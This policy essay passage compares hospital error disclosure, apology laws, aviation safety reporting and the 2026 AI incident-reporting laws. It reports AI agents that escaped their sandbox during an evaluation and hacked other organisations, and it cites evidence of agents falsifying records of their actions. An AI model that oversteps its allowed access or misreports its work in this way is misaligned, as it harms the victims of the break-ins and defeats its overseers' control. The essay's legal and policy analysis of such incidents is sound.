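The later results from Michigan and Massachusetts did not bear out that fear for hospitals, but the fear is more reasonable for a fault in a widely used product. Take an invented case in which one fault harms 1,000 users in the same way. If the company stays silent, 3% of them discover the cause and win $225,000 each:

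0.03 × 1,000 × $225,000 = $6.75 million.

If the company discloses the fault and offers $75,000 to anyone affected, it spends $6.75 million when 90 people accept, the same as if it had stayed silent, and $37.5 million when 500 accept. Smaller payments per person can therefore add up to a larger total. The calculation leaves out legal fees and punitive damages, both of which would make silence more expensive.

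A Massachusetts hospital could truthfully tell most patients that it had done nothing wrong, but a company with one faulty model can't easily tell some users that the model was faulty and others that it wasn't. The company can still dispute whether the fault caused a particular injury, as Merck did with Vioxx and OpenAI is doing in the suicide cases. Such disputes would make it hard to run a programme of quick compensation offers after a death linked to a chatbot, because the company and the family may disagree about almost everything except what the chatbot wrote.

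Michigan's hospitals also faced less legal risk than a large AI company does. State law capped some damages, and anyone suing the university itself had to use a court without juries. The health system insured all its staff through its own insurance company and usually settled in the institution's name, so a doctor who admitted an error rarely ended up in the national database of malpractice payments.

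The programme would suit incidents with a few identifiable victims much better. When Claude models broke into several organisations' systems, Anthropic could work out whom it had harmed, tell them what happened and offer to pay for repairs without inviting claims from millions of users. In such cases, the hospital evidence is a fairly good reason to think that being open with victims need not cost more than silence.

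### Why laws protecting apologies worked less well

Thirty-nine states have tried to get some of the same benefits more cheaply by passing apology laws, which stop a patient from using a doctor's apology as evidence. Legislators hoped that more apologies would mean fewer lawsuits. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) tested this using an insurer's records from 2004 to 2011, including claims that ended without payment. The insurer covered about 90% of US physicians in one specialty, which the paper does not name in order to protect the insurer.

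Apology laws had no substantial effect on the chance of a claim or the average payment for doctors who regularly performed surgery. For other doctors in the specialty, the laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment. A later study, *Insuring Apologies* (McMichael, 2020), found that the laws raised malpractice insurance premiums by 10–16%, or about $5,000 a year for a surgeon.

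Earlier research was more encouraging. *Does Sorry Work?* (Ho and Liu, 2011) found that apology laws could speed up settlements and reduce payments. Ross and Newman report that the average payment in Ho and Liu's data fell by about 13%. But the data came from a public database that leaves out payments made by hospitals and claims that end without payment. If a law encouraged many weak lawsuits that patients later lost, the extra cost would not appear in the data. McMichael and colleagues had more complete records, but for only one specialty, so their result may not hold for all doctors.

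The harm to non-surgeons most likely arose because patients learned something new from the apology. A patient who falls ill after an operation already has reason to suspect the surgeon. Someone who becomes ill after years of seeing the same family doctor may not suspect a mistake until the doctor apologizes. The law keeps the apology out of court, but the patient can still hire a lawyer and look for other evidence.

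Most of these laws also protect only expressions of sympathy. Ross and Newman count nine states that protect admissions of fault as well. McMichael and colleagues left those states out of their analysis, so their findings don't show what would happen if the law protected a complete apology. A hospital programme goes much further than the laws they studied.

| What the patient gets | Hospital disclosure programme | Typical apology law |
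|---|---|---|
| Investigation | The hospital reviews what happened | The law does not require one |
| Explanation | The hospital explains its findings and admits any error it found | The doctor may offer only sympathy |
| Compensation | The hospital offers it when an error caused serious harm | The patient has to make a claim |
| Reason to believe a denial | The hospital admits fault in other cases | None |

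The last row may matter most. Kachalia and colleagues suggested that because Michigan's hospitals were open about their errors, patients and their lawyers were more willing to accept that no error had occurred in other cases. A doctor who only expresses regret gives a suspicious patient no such reassurance. McMichael and colleagues acknowledged that the programmes had produced better results than the laws, and advised doctors to apologise only as part of a programme.

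Reviews can hide this difference. *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims*, a review of ways to reduce complaints against doctors, grouped programmes with apology laws and found mostly reductions in claims and costs. A legislator who read only that summary might expect an apology law to have the same effects as a programme.

Alerting people to a possible claim is probably riskier for an AI company than for a doctor. Few users can tell whether a chatbot's behaviour was a known fault, a rare accident or a response to something they wrote. Publicly expressing regret could lead many of them to look again at an old conversation. If the company adds no explanation or offer, it risks new claims without giving people much reason to drop them. California's apology law would not solve that problem, because it protects only expressions of sympathy.

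### What share prices reveal about recalls

Economists have tried to measure the cost of bad news by studying share prices. In an event study, they estimate how a company's shares would normally have moved on the day of an announcement, given what the whole market did, and subtract that from the actual change. If a company worth $50 billion falls by 2.5% on a day when its shares would normally have risen by 0.5%, the abnormal change is

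−2.5% − 0.5% = −3%, a loss of $1.5 billion.

If repairs will cost $300 million, investors must expect another $1.2 billion in lawsuits, lost sales and other damage.

Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman used this method to study drug and car recalls in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985). They found that shareholders lost far more than the direct cost of repairing or destroying the products. The study became standard evidence that markets punish unsafe companies severely, perhaps enough to make them careful without much help from regulators.

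George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly (1988) challenged the evidence on cars in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers: A Reexamination*. After correcting problems in the original sample, they found little evidence that recalls significantly reduced the wealth of carmakers' shareholders. They did not re-examine the drug recalls, so their criticism does not apply to that half of the earlier result.

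Recalls could plausibly affect drug companies and carmakers differently. Carmakers recall vehicles often, usually for faults a dealer can repair, and investors may already expect a certain number each year. A drug recall can end a product's sales, as happened with Vioxx. An AI incident could resemble either. Withdrawing a sycophantic update after a few days is closer to a routine car recall, while a court order to stop selling chatbots to teenagers would be closer to losing a drug.

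Neither study compared openness with silence, because every company they covered had announced a recall. The change in share price combines the bad news about the product with any credit for coming forward, and nobody can observe how the price would have moved if the company had hidden the defect. For the decision rule described earlier, event studies can help estimate the cost of disclosure but not the cost of getting caught.

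The method would also work poorly for very large AI companies. If a company is worth $1 trillion, an incident that costs it $1 billion lowers the share price by 0.1%, which ordinary daily movements would hide. Researchers could therefore learn almost nothing from a flat share price about the harm to users or the lawsuits they might bring.

### What experiments on crisis statements tested

Experiments can separate what a company did from how it responded. Researchers describe the same crisis to every participant, vary only the company's response, and ask them what they think of the company. Timothy Coombs and Sherry Holladay (2008) did this in *Comparing Apology to Equivalent Crisis Response Strategies*. They suspected that earlier studies had made apology look especially effective by comparing it with much less considerate responses, such as denial. When they compared apology with sympathy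 and compensation instead, all three protected the company's reputation about equally well.

This helps a company's lawyers, because the company can show concern through sympathy and compensation without admitting fault. OpenAI roughly followed this advice when it offered the Raine family sympathy while denying that ChatGPT had caused their son's death. But its message also shows the limits of the experiment, because the participants had no reason to doubt the company's sincerity, whereas reporters could compare OpenAI's sympathy with its court filing on the same day.

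The finding also seems to conflict with medical research. Ross and Newman report that people who receive only an expression of regret are less likely to forgive than those who receive a full apology, and that a partial apology can be worse than none. Differences in audience probably explain much of the conflict. Coombs and Holladay asked people to judge a company that had not hurt them, and those people may care mainly about whether the company seems considerate. An injured person is more likely to want to know who was at fault.

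An AI company needs to persuade both the people injured in an incident and the bystanders, who include most of its customers. Sympathy may be enough to keep those customers, but it may do little to keep the injured from suing. When thousands of people could sue, a statement that does well in a reputation survey could still fail to prevent lawsuits.

Other experiments have examined whether it helps to reveal bad news before somebody else does, a tactic called stealing thunder. In *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (1993), Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle tested it on students acting as jurors. Some heard a lawyer disclose a damaging fact about their own side, while others heard it first from the opponent. The fact did less damage when the lawyer disclosed it first. In *Stealing Thunder* (2005), Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen found something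 similar for companies. People thought a company was more credible when it broke the news of its own crisis, and those who found it more credible tended to see the crisis as less severe.

In both experiments, the audience learned the bad news either way. They are good evidence about the order of disclosure, but they do not test the choice that tempts companies most, which is to say nothing and hope nobody finds out. OpenAI's situation in July 2026 was close to that of the experiments because exposure was almost certain, but Anthropic's was not.

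The courtroom result should apply to a large group of lawsuits better than the reputation result does. Each jury hears its case separately, and a company that has already admitted a weakness can present it before the plaintiff's lawyer does. The benefit may be small if the plaintiff uses the same admission to prove a defect. An early admission could also lead more people to sue, which an experiment that starts with a trial can't measure.

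### How often the lawyers won the argument

When a company faces an accusation, its lawyers and public-relations advisers often give it opposite advice. Kathy Fitzpatrick and Maureen Shubow Rubin (1995) described the two approaches in *Public Relations vs. Legal Strategies in Organizational Crisis Decisions*. Under the legal strategy, an organisation says as little as possible, denies guilt, cites privacy or company policy, and shifts or shares the blame. Under the public-relations strategy, it investigates, speaks candidly, admits a problem if there is one, and announces what it will change.

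They then examined news coverage of organisations accused of sexual harassment and found that most had followed the legal strategy. Some mixed the two strategies, for instance by denying fault while expressing regret. OpenAI's response to the Raines would count as mixed.

The study shows which strategies organisations chose, but it doesn't show whether those were good choices. An employer that truthfully denied an accusation would count as following the legal strategy. News reports also miss advice that executives rejected in private and disputes that never became public. Harassment accusations usually involve a few people, whose privacy is a good reason to say little.

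An AI company with thousands of possible plaintiffs has more reason to listen to its lawyers, because every plaintiff could quote the same careless sentence in a complaint. But it also has more customers to reassure and more regulators to satisfy. OpenAI seems to choose its approach by subject, publishing accounts of faults in its models but letting its lawyers respond to claims about individual deaths.

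### Who responds to AI incidents

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, looked for company responses in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm and near harm involving AI. They downloaded it in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Since the start of 2023, its editors had been marking reports that contained a public response from the system's developer or the organisation using it. Only 48 incidents, or 5%, had a report marked this way.

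Even that figure was too high. Richards and colleagues read the 163 reports that the editors had marked as responses and found that only five met the database's own definition of an official response. Most of the others recorded reactions from victims, campaigners or politicians, or comments that a company had given to a reporter. These company comments often shifted the blame. For example, when a hospital algorithm for detecting sepsis made more errors than its maker had advertised, a spokesperson pointed out that customers could adjust it themselves.

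The official responses included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release, and a report on a security robot that had hit a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. Neither company could easily have denied what happened. Richards and colleagues found that the companies promised to improve but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently.

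The study also found that responses were less common when it was clearer who was responsible. The same organisation had built and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with responses. Incidents in which nobody knew who had built or used the system made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with responses. Most of these incidents involved deepfakes. After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, the database recorded 21 responses, as parents, police and legislators reacted.

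Almost none of the marked reports were official company responses, so these percentages mainly reflect which incidents provoked a public reaction. They do not establish that companies keep quiet because they can be sued. The gap between 45% and 33% is also only about six incidents out of 48. A deepfake with no known maker may attract more comment because victims have nobody to sue and turn to politicians instead.

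There is some evidence that companies respond more fully to organisations than to individual users. Microsoft opened a formal inquiry within a month when its AI harmed another organisation, but wrote only a blog post about its chatbot Tay. Richards and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and it depends heavily on a few cases. When large technology companies responded substantially to harmed users, existing trading or data laws had usually forced them to. Richards and colleagues found no responses from large AI developers when another business had caused harm using the developer's language model.

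The Hugging Face break-in fits this pattern because the company had its own records of the attack, whereas a single user would usually have to sue to get similar records. A company with thousands of users may therefore feel little pressure from any one of them until they combine their claims or a state takes up their case.

The database has a strong sampling bias, as Richards and colleagues emphasise. It depends on news reports, almost all in English, and reporters prefer surprising or controversial stories. A few volunteers and editors submit many of the entries, so their interests can make one kind of incident look common. Like any public database, it also omits incidents that companies hid. When an entry shows no company response, the company may still have made a statement that the editors didn't find.

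The 2025 snapshot also predates OpenAI's account of the sycophantic update and the long reports on the 2026 break-ins. A new count would probably include more official responses and much better ones. Researchers would have to track lawsuits, payments and lost customers after similar incidents, some with a public analysis and some without, to find out what those responses cost. The Massachusetts researchers made a similar comparison between hospitals with and without a disclosure programme.

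## Rules that require reports and limit their use in court

Michigan's hospitals chose to admit their errors, but a legislature can require a whole industry to report incidents. It can also limit how regulators and plaintiffs use the reports. US aviation has relied on both kinds of rule for about 50 years. The new AI laws require reports but do almost nothing to limit their use in lawsuits.

### How aviation separates learning from blame

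On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded in 1975 by offering limited immunity to people who reported mistakes. Many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Analysts at its Aviation Safety Reporting System read each report, sometimes phone the sender for details, and remove names and other identifying information. They return the slip with the sender's name on it as proof of filing, and publish many of the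 reports in a database that anyone can search.

Under section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations, the FAA cannot use a report to NASA to punish anyone unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. NASA passes on reports of accidents and crimes with the names attached. FAA policy adds a limited waiver for violations that the FAA discovers by other means, such as radar records. The FAA may still put the violation on a pilot's record, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot reported the event to NASA within 10 days. The waiver excludes deliberate violations, crimes, accidents and cases in which the pilot was not qualified or competent to fly. It also excludes anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

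The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that cannot fine anyone, investigates aircraft crashes and publishes reports on their probable cause. Airlines and manufacturers lend it engineers who know the aircraft, but it does not let them send lawyers or anyone who represents insurers or people claiming damages. Under section 1154(b) of Title 49 of the US Code, nobody may use any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. Rival airlines can still read the report and learn from it.

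This rule still leaves plaintiffs with several sources of evidence. Courts can admit the factual reports that investigators write along the way, which NTSB regulations distinguish from the final report. Investigators can testify in a deposition about what they found, but not about what they think caused the accident. Plaintiffs can also hire their own experts, question the airline's staff and demand its maintenance records in discovery. The ban doesn't cover an airline's own documents either, and the jury in the Bali case saw Pan Am's internal safety review.

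Plaintiffs have to prove the cause again at their own expense. Law firms can afford that after a crash that killed 100 people, but a single injured chatbot user would find it much harder.

### The AI reporting rules in December 2026

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers companies that train a "frontier model", meaning one that takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Its most extensive requirements apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds and takes effect on January 1, 2027, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

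The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act sets no fixed deadline, but a voluntary code of practice adds deadlines and other details for companies that sign it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, has summarised these details.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
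|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | Death or injury after a model escapes control or someone tampers with or steals it; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Nearly the same | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe an incident occurred; the same 24-hour rule | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code |
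| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Is it public? | No, only anonymised yearly totals from 2027 | No, only anonymised yearly totals from 2028 | No, officials must protect confidential information |
| Can plaintiffs use it in a lawsuit? | The law does not prevent it | The law does not prevent it | The Act does not prevent it, so national courts decide |
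| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both state laws require every frontier developer to report incidents, but they allow fines only against large developers that fail to do so. A start-up with an advanced model but little revenue would not face these fines.

Other developers would learn very little from a California report even if they could read it. Companies filling in the state's form give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether they were using the model internally. Companies that follow the EU code have to report much more, including the chain of events, the harm, the corrective actions and an analysis of the root cause. New York could move closer to the EU's approach, because its new office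 can write rules requiring further information after an incident.

The deadlines also affect how reliable a report can be. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, 2026. If both state laws had applied, New York's deadline would have been July 23 and California's August 4. OpenAI's first public explanation, on July 21, was wrong about the agents' motive, so a report filed by New York's deadline would probably have contained the same mistake. Both states let a company amend its report but do not require it to. The EU code requires updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, which gives the company time to investigate before it must finish its report.

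A California company's report is confidential but has no special protection in court. SB 53 exempts it from the state's public records law, so a journalist cannot use that law to get a copy. A plaintiff can still demand one from the company in discovery, and SB 53 expressly preserves existing rights and remedies. The report would probably count as a party admission. The company could object that the law required the report, but in the Bali case the Ninth Circuit treated legal compulsion as a reason to admit one.

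New York's RAISE Act gives reports no more protection. People harmed in an incident cannot sue under the Act, but they keep any claims they already had, according to IRMI, which publishes guidance on risk and insurance. The Act also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else caused the harm.

Neither California nor New York has an agency that, like NASA, collects reports and keeps them from the people who impose penalties. California's emergency office may send reports to other state agencies, and the state's attorney general sues companies that break the law. New York's office must consider sending reports to that state's attorney general. A company's lawyers would therefore have to assume that a prosecutor might read the full report.

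SB 53 also makes it harder to hide an incident. It protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they warn the attorney general or federal authorities about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally and update them every month.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in fell outside California's law

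California's law did not clearly require OpenAI to report the break-in to the state. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The first claim is mostly right, but the law's exclusion for evaluations is narrower than KQED suggests.

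SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One way this could happen is a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight. The agents carried out such an attack, but the damage was far below the threshold. They also escaped OpenAI's control, but that counts only if it causes death or injury. The same condition applies to stealing a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and there is no sign that the agents did this.

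The category for deception requires no injury. A company must report a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against the company to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Only this category excludes evaluations, and it excludes only those "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, not their willingness to deceive OpenAI, so the exclusion might not have applied.

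OpenAI could reply that its agents mostly exploited software flaws, and that a break-in at one company did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. That is probably the better reading of the law. But it is open to dispute because METR has evidence that some agents falsified records of their actions in small tests, and a company deciding whether to report should not have to rely on such a fine distinction.

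The larger weakness is that most of SB 53's definition depends on how much harm an incident caused. NASA's system mostly collects mistakes that hurt nobody, such as the United crew's narrow escape in 1974. A warning about the signs OpenAI's staff missed before the break-in could have helped other developers, but California's law would almost certainly not have required one.

### Proposed amendments and federal pre-emption

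Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, before signing Wiener's SB 53. In July 2026 Wiener told KQED that he still thought the law was strong. By September he was calling the result a mistake, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

In August, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI may have changed its mind about the danger, but it also had a commercial reason to support wider reporting. It had already suffered the bad publicity, and a stronger law would make rivals disclose similar incidents.

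No amendment to SB 53's definition of an incident appears to have become law. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) gives September 30 as the governor's deadline for signing the year's bills. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still described important choices about how to implement the law as open. Even a prompt amendment would probably not have applied retroactively to a break-in in July.

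Congress could replace the state rules. A draft federal bill in June would override state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would also override state AI laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December.

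How a federal law affected lawsuits would depend on its wording. Congress could replace SB 53's reporting duty without affecting ordinary injury claims, or it could write a clause broad enough to block some of those claims too. A federal duty of care might instead help plaintiffs by setting a standard they could show a company had failed to meet. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already allow for a narrower federal role, because each lets its state accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule.

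### Whether the fines are large enough

A fine makes silence more expensive only if somebody discovers the incident. In the invented starting case for the decision rule described earlier, disclosure costs 80 units, silence costs 200 if the facts come out, and the chance of that is 0.3. Adding a fine F for failing to report makes disclosure cheaper when

0.3 × (200 + F) > 80, or F > about 67.

If each unit is worth $1 million, the fine would have to exceed about $67 million. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would raise the expected cost of silence only from $60 million to $60.3 million. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of annual turnover, would exceed $67 million for any company with turnover above about $2.2 billion.

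Confidentiality probably does more than California's fine to encourage reporting. A confidential report might cause no reputational harm, which would cut the cost of reporting in this example from $80 million to $60 million. The $1 million fine would then be just enough to make reporting the cheaper choice. This close result depends on the numbers chosen, but it shows why a company might report to the state and still refuse to publish. The state would learn about the incident, while other developers would have to wait for its anonymised yearly totals.

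They may not learn much from those totals. NASA can hide a pilot's identity among many thousands of others, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. California's emergency office may have to remove almost every technical detail to keep readers from guessing which company had the incident. It must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or a company's cybersecurity.

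### Private sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

Companies can also warn each other directly. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving tests or safeguards.

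The Forum argues that private sharing suits near misses better than mandatory reporting. It says members will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors, and that a regulator that required reports of every anomaly might miss the serious ones. The Forum also warns lawmakers not to let participation in a sharing scheme trigger a legal duty to report. Aviation offers some support for this view, since people report to NASA voluntarily.

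The Forum's members benefit if legislators leave the reporting of near misses to them, because they would have to comply with any broader reporting law. The Forum says its first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but gives no examples that outsiders could check. In a comparison from around the end of 2025, the Future of Life Institute called the details of how the agreement worked "unclear". NASA publishes reports for everyone, but start-ups, universities and victims outside the Forum get nothing from its exchange.

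The summer's break-ins also raise doubts about how well the exchange works. OpenAI's staff saw the first warning signs in May, but Anthropic did not search its own test records until OpenAI publicly admitted its role in July. If OpenAI shared a warning privately before then, it does not seem to have prompted Anthropic to look.

### What listed companies must tell investors

A company that sells shares to the public must file an annual report (Form 10-K) and a Form 8-K after certain important events. Since 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, has required an 8-K within four business days after a company decides that a cybersecurity incident is material. An event is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. To judge whether a possible event is material, courts weigh how likely it is against how much it would matter.

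*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar item for AI incidents. A company would report a material event, such as a model mispricing loans, a long outage or an error that requires it to compensate customers. It would also have to explain in its annual report who oversees its AI, what the main risks are and how it manages them.

To show the need for this, they collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings made between November 2022 and September 2025. Of the filings a small language model could process, it classified 4,952 as positive in tone, 1,367 as negative and 1,121 as neutral. Companies mostly used the form to announce deals and financial results, and seldom mentioned safety. A language model can misclassify tone, and companies may simply have had more good news than bad, but the pattern fits Allmendinger and colleagues' finding that filings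 rarely cover harms to society.

OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when Strauss and colleagues wrote, so neither had to file these reports. The researchers wanted Congress to reverse 2012 changes that let large companies raise money privately for longer. Anthropic has since listed its shares and must now file the reports, while OpenAI remains private. Two companies with nearly identical incidents may therefore have to disclose different things.

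Materiality also makes the proposal less useful for learning about AI failures. Suppose an incident has a 10% chance of costing its developer $500 million, an expected loss of $50 million. That is 2.5% of the value of a $2 billion company, which investors would want to know about, but only 0.005% of the value of a $1 trillion company. Lawyers also consider effects that are harder to measure, such as the risk of losing a licence or customers' trust, but the largest developers could still decide that many serious incidents are too small to report.

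An investor filing would also describe an incident's effect on the business more than its technical cause. The filing offers a company no special protection, since injured users could quote it and shareholders could sue if it was misleading. Its main advantage over a report to California is that anyone can read it within days.

### Would protection bring out more reports?

Supporters of reporting protections can point to pilots, who began sending NASA large numbers of reports once the FAA could no longer use them for punishment. Without such protections, many lawyers who handle data breaches tell investigators not to write a report because a plaintiff might obtain it, and plaintiffs gain nothing from the right to use a report that was never written.

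Pilots have reasons to be candid that an AI company lacks. A pilot is on the aircraft and may die if someone repeats the mistake, and a report to NASA usually concerns one person's honest mistake. An AI company's executives do not face the same danger as its users, and their lawyers would review every sentence of a report. The success of NASA's reporting program is therefore better evidence for protecting individual engineers who report a concern than for protecting the company that employs them.

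Victims could also lose evidence they cannot get any other way. Families of people who died after using a chatbot can read the conversation, but they cannot see how the company trained the model or which warnings its staff ignored. GM's history suggests that a company might exploit a broad protection by reporting a known defect, continuing to sell the product, and then arguing that later victims could not use the report to prove what it had known.

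Limiting the use of reports in court could also weaken deterrence. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an AI supplier deciding how much to spend on preventing harm. In the model, the supplier does the paperwork its customers require but spends too little on prevention if regulators struggle to gather evidence against it. Incident reports help by giving regulators evidence that the supplier does not control. Liability tied to the harm itself also helps, even when regulators cannot check what the supplier did.

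Burnat and Davidson's model implies a trade-off, because a protection that brings in more reports strengthens the first incentive but may weaken the second. The model cannot show which effect is larger, because the share of incidents that reach the regulator is fixed and the supplier never decides whether to report. They also tested their reasoning with values they chose, not data from real companies.

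The case for protecting reports from use in court also depends on whether the law already requires them. Protecting voluntary reports can bring out information that would otherwise stay hidden. If a company has to report anyway, victims lose evidence and the public may get nothing in return. This objection is weaker when regulators rarely discover unreported incidents, because a company can then treat the legal duty as almost voluntary. A company can also satisfy California's form with a few careful sentences, so protection could be worth the lost evidence if it led companies to give a full account.

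The case for keeping reports out of court is therefore strongest for detailed accounts of near misses, when nobody has been hurt and the company could easily say nothing. It is much weaker for a basic notice that someone has died. But even a near-miss report could help later victims prove that the company knew of the danger before they were hurt.

### Protecting the analysis but not the facts

One possible compromise, modelled on the NTSB rule, is to let plaintiffs use the evidence behind an investigation but not the investigators' conclusions. Hospitals have a similar arrangement under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. If a hospital sends its analysis of an error to an approved safety organisation, plaintiffs generally cannot obtain that analysis. They can still get the patient's medical records, and the hospital cannot hide an existing record by sending a copy to the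 organisation. The public doesn't see the analysis either, so the arrangement helps hospitals learn but doesn't give outsiders the kind of account that the NTSB publishes.

The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), which concerned a fatal crash at an intersection in Washington state. A federal law protected information that local governments gathered when applying for money to make dangerous roads safer. The court held that the law protected documents gathered for that purpose, but not accident reports that another agency held for its own reasons. The victim's family could ask the sheriff for the reports, but could not obtain the copies that the county's public works department had collected.

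For an AI incident, the facts would include activity logs, test results, the model version, alerts and the messages staff sent at the time. The analysis would include conclusions about the cause, judgements about what staff should have done, and recommendations. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in contains both. California could still use OpenAI's own records to prove that an alert on June 27 led responders to a test that they allowed to continue, but it could not quote OpenAI's later concession that the company might have responded sooner.

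If a company's criticism of its own decisions could not be used as evidence, the state would lose evidence that is more persuasive than an outside expert's criticism. But OpenAI might be more willing to publish such criticism under that rule. Other developers would then get OpenAI's explanation, and the state would still have the records it needed to prove its case.

Requiring reports while limiting their use in court works only if the evidence is preserved. A crashed aircraft leaves wreckage and flight recorders, but an AI company can retrain a model and delete its logs. A law that protects reports would therefore also need to make the company keep the logs and a working copy of the model as it was at the time of the incident. The privilege that Schwarcz and colleagues proposed for data breaches comes with similar duties to preserve or disclose evidence.

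Lawmakers would also have to decide how plaintiffs may prove when a company knew about a danger. The date an engineer reported a fault is a fact, even if the only clear record of it is in the analysis. Lawmakers could let plaintiffs prove that a company filed a report, when it did so and which fault the report described, but exclude the company's explanation of the cause. The company then could not use a protected report to hide what it knew from a later victim.

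The protection could depend on how the company behaved. The FAA denies its waiver to pilots who deliberately broke a rule, and an AI law could exclude companies that filed a false report or kept running a system they knew to be dangerous. The law could also protect the analysis only if the company published it, with redactions for security and privacy. A company that wanted to keep its conclusions secret would have to rely on ordinary privilege.

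Plaintiffs would benefit from a published incident report even if they could not show it to a jury. Their lawyers could read that staff had missed an alert on a particular day and then demand the alert itself. A ban on using the report in court therefore harms victims less than a privilege that hides the whole report. It also protects companies less, so some might still choose to write nothing.

A state could not easily keep safety analyses out of court on its own. When federal courts hear a claim under state law, they usually follow state law on privilege but apply their own rules on most other questions of evidence. A California ban on using safety analyses as evidence might apply in state court but not in federal court, unless lawmakers wrote it as a privilege. Other states' courts might not follow it either. Congress could set one rule for the whole country, as it did for NTSB reports.

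New York's new office could test part of the idea sooner by using its rule-making power to require a root-cause analysis after each incident. But its reports would stay confidential. The RAISE Act also preserves plaintiffs' existing rights, so companies would have to write down the explanation that most worries their lawyers, with no guarantee that a jury would never see it.
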